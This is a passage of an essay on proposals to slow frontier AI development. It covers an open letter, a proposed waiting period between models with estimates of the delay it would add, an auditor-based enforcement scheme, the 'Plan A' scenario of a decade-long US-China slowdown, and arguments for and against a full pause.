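The length of the interval is partly a choice, because people decide when to train a model and what to use it for. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported on 28 July that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed the letter. It now has 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist.

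The signatories don't say how long a delay should last, and the tools would add no time until somebody used them. The signatories want the option to slow down because no company or country wants to do so alone. To use that option, governments would need a way to check that their rivals had slowed down too.

Even some signatories wanted to move faster than the letter proposed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. Jurkovic also recommends pressing the companies and the state of California directly. An international inspection system has to be built step by step, which could easily take longer than the time left.

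### A waiting period between models

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law requiring a company that had trained a much more capable model to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. Meanwhile, Anthropic will observe a 14-day wait as an experiment. That wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also postponed a training run by six weeks.

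Two groups have used the AI Futures Project's model to calculate how much time this would add. The first two columns of delays come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and the last from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
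|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days, or 60 to 90 in Lifland's figures | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays are short because a company can keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose the new model would make research 1.7 times as fast as people alone, and the old one makes it 1.6 times as fast. A 60-day wait then delays research by less than four days. If the new model would make research ten times as fast and the old one five times, the same wait delays research by 30 days, so waiting causes longer delays as AI takes over the work.

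Lifland estimates that postponing the training run delays dangerous abilities even less, by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. His figures for the 60-to-90-day wait are generous in another way, because he assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, while Amodei's would cover only models with much greater abilities.

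Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock's 126 days are 2.1 times as long as the wait. At that ratio, gaining an extra year would require waiting almost six months after each model, and gaining two would require waiting nearly a year. The waits would probably have to be even longer, since the ratio was 2.6 for the 14-day wait and seems to fall as waits get longer.

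Somebody would also need to enforce the rule. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version of a model. The company could then use that version only for safety tests until the wait was over, unless the auditor allowed an exception in an emergency. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Training could continue during the wait, because stopping it would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing.

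The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports the wait but would have it begin only when the company releases the model to the public. According to the summary in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), letting customers use a powerful model is less dangerous than letting it build its successor, so a company afraid to release a model should not let it build its successor. Starting the wait at release would also give outsiders time to find problems, but it might push companies to release models they would rather have kept back.

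Harsher critics think the proposal is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that waiting 14 days for each of six more generations of models would delay progress by only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait. He thinks a company that believes it might destroy the world should stop, whether or not its competitors do. Lifland welcomes the wait but believes making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes the two countries would probably have to slow down together.

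Amodei opposes halting AI development entirely. He considers a halt infeasible, thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and believes companies can build AI safely. But if making AI safe requires a step that takes three years, four extra months will be enough only if the interval was already nearly three years long.

### Ten more years

*AI 2040*, a scenario by Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes a much longer delay in detail. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The team calls this Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

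Both countries first declare where their AI computers are and pause all new training. After long negotiations, training resumes, but every leading company must publish its algorithms and give others access to its models. The governments can then ban any method that looks too dangerous. The extra decade is for learning to make AI safe and spreading control of it widely. It is long enough for three successive three-year trials, but not for raising a generation of genetically enhanced researchers.

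Plan A lengthens the time to superintelligence, but it would not postpone the transformation itself by ten years. In the scenario, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or 70% a year. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, says that only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the middle of the decade. That is already a bigger change than the Industrial Revolution. People would have to rewrite labour law and reorganise schools in much less than ten years.

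The plan also has a dangerous side effect, which Davidson describes in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Countries go on building data centres while the agreement holds, so if it collapsed, they could restart the race with far more computing power. Davidson considers an intelligence explosion ten times as fast, which would shrink a one-year transition to about five weeks. He also notes that the banned algorithms would be public, so a country that broke the agreement could use all of them at once, and more countries and companies would be able to try.

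The AI Futures Project proposes putting each country's new data centres within the other's reach, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the agreement broke down, each government would destroy its own machines before its rival could seize them. This might work, but it requires leaders to destroy some of the most valuable equipment on Earth during a crisis, when they would most want to keep it.

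Politics may be the bigger obstacle. The scenario assumes that China behaves as it really would, while the United States acts in its own and the world's best interests. A reader of the announcement doubts that American politicians will see AI and China as a single problem by 2028, and thinks they might take over the AI companies instead. The team expects strong opposition from those companies.

A simpler alternative is to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would hold off superintelligence until people can develop it safely. The paper admits that inspections might leak sensitive information and that industry and financial markets would lose money, but argues that a race would be worse. The AI Futures Project has some sympathy for this plan but prefers Plan A, because it thinks even a well-run pause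 could plausibly collapse within about ten years and lead to another race.

Others fear that a pause would last too long. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on a wave of investment that would be hard to restart. If investors lost confidence, AI would advance only through the slow improvement of computer chips, and superintelligence might never come, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The AI companies' revenue makes a complete collapse hard to imagine, but a long slump is possible. Anyone who thinks society needs decades to get ready might see that as a reason to pause.
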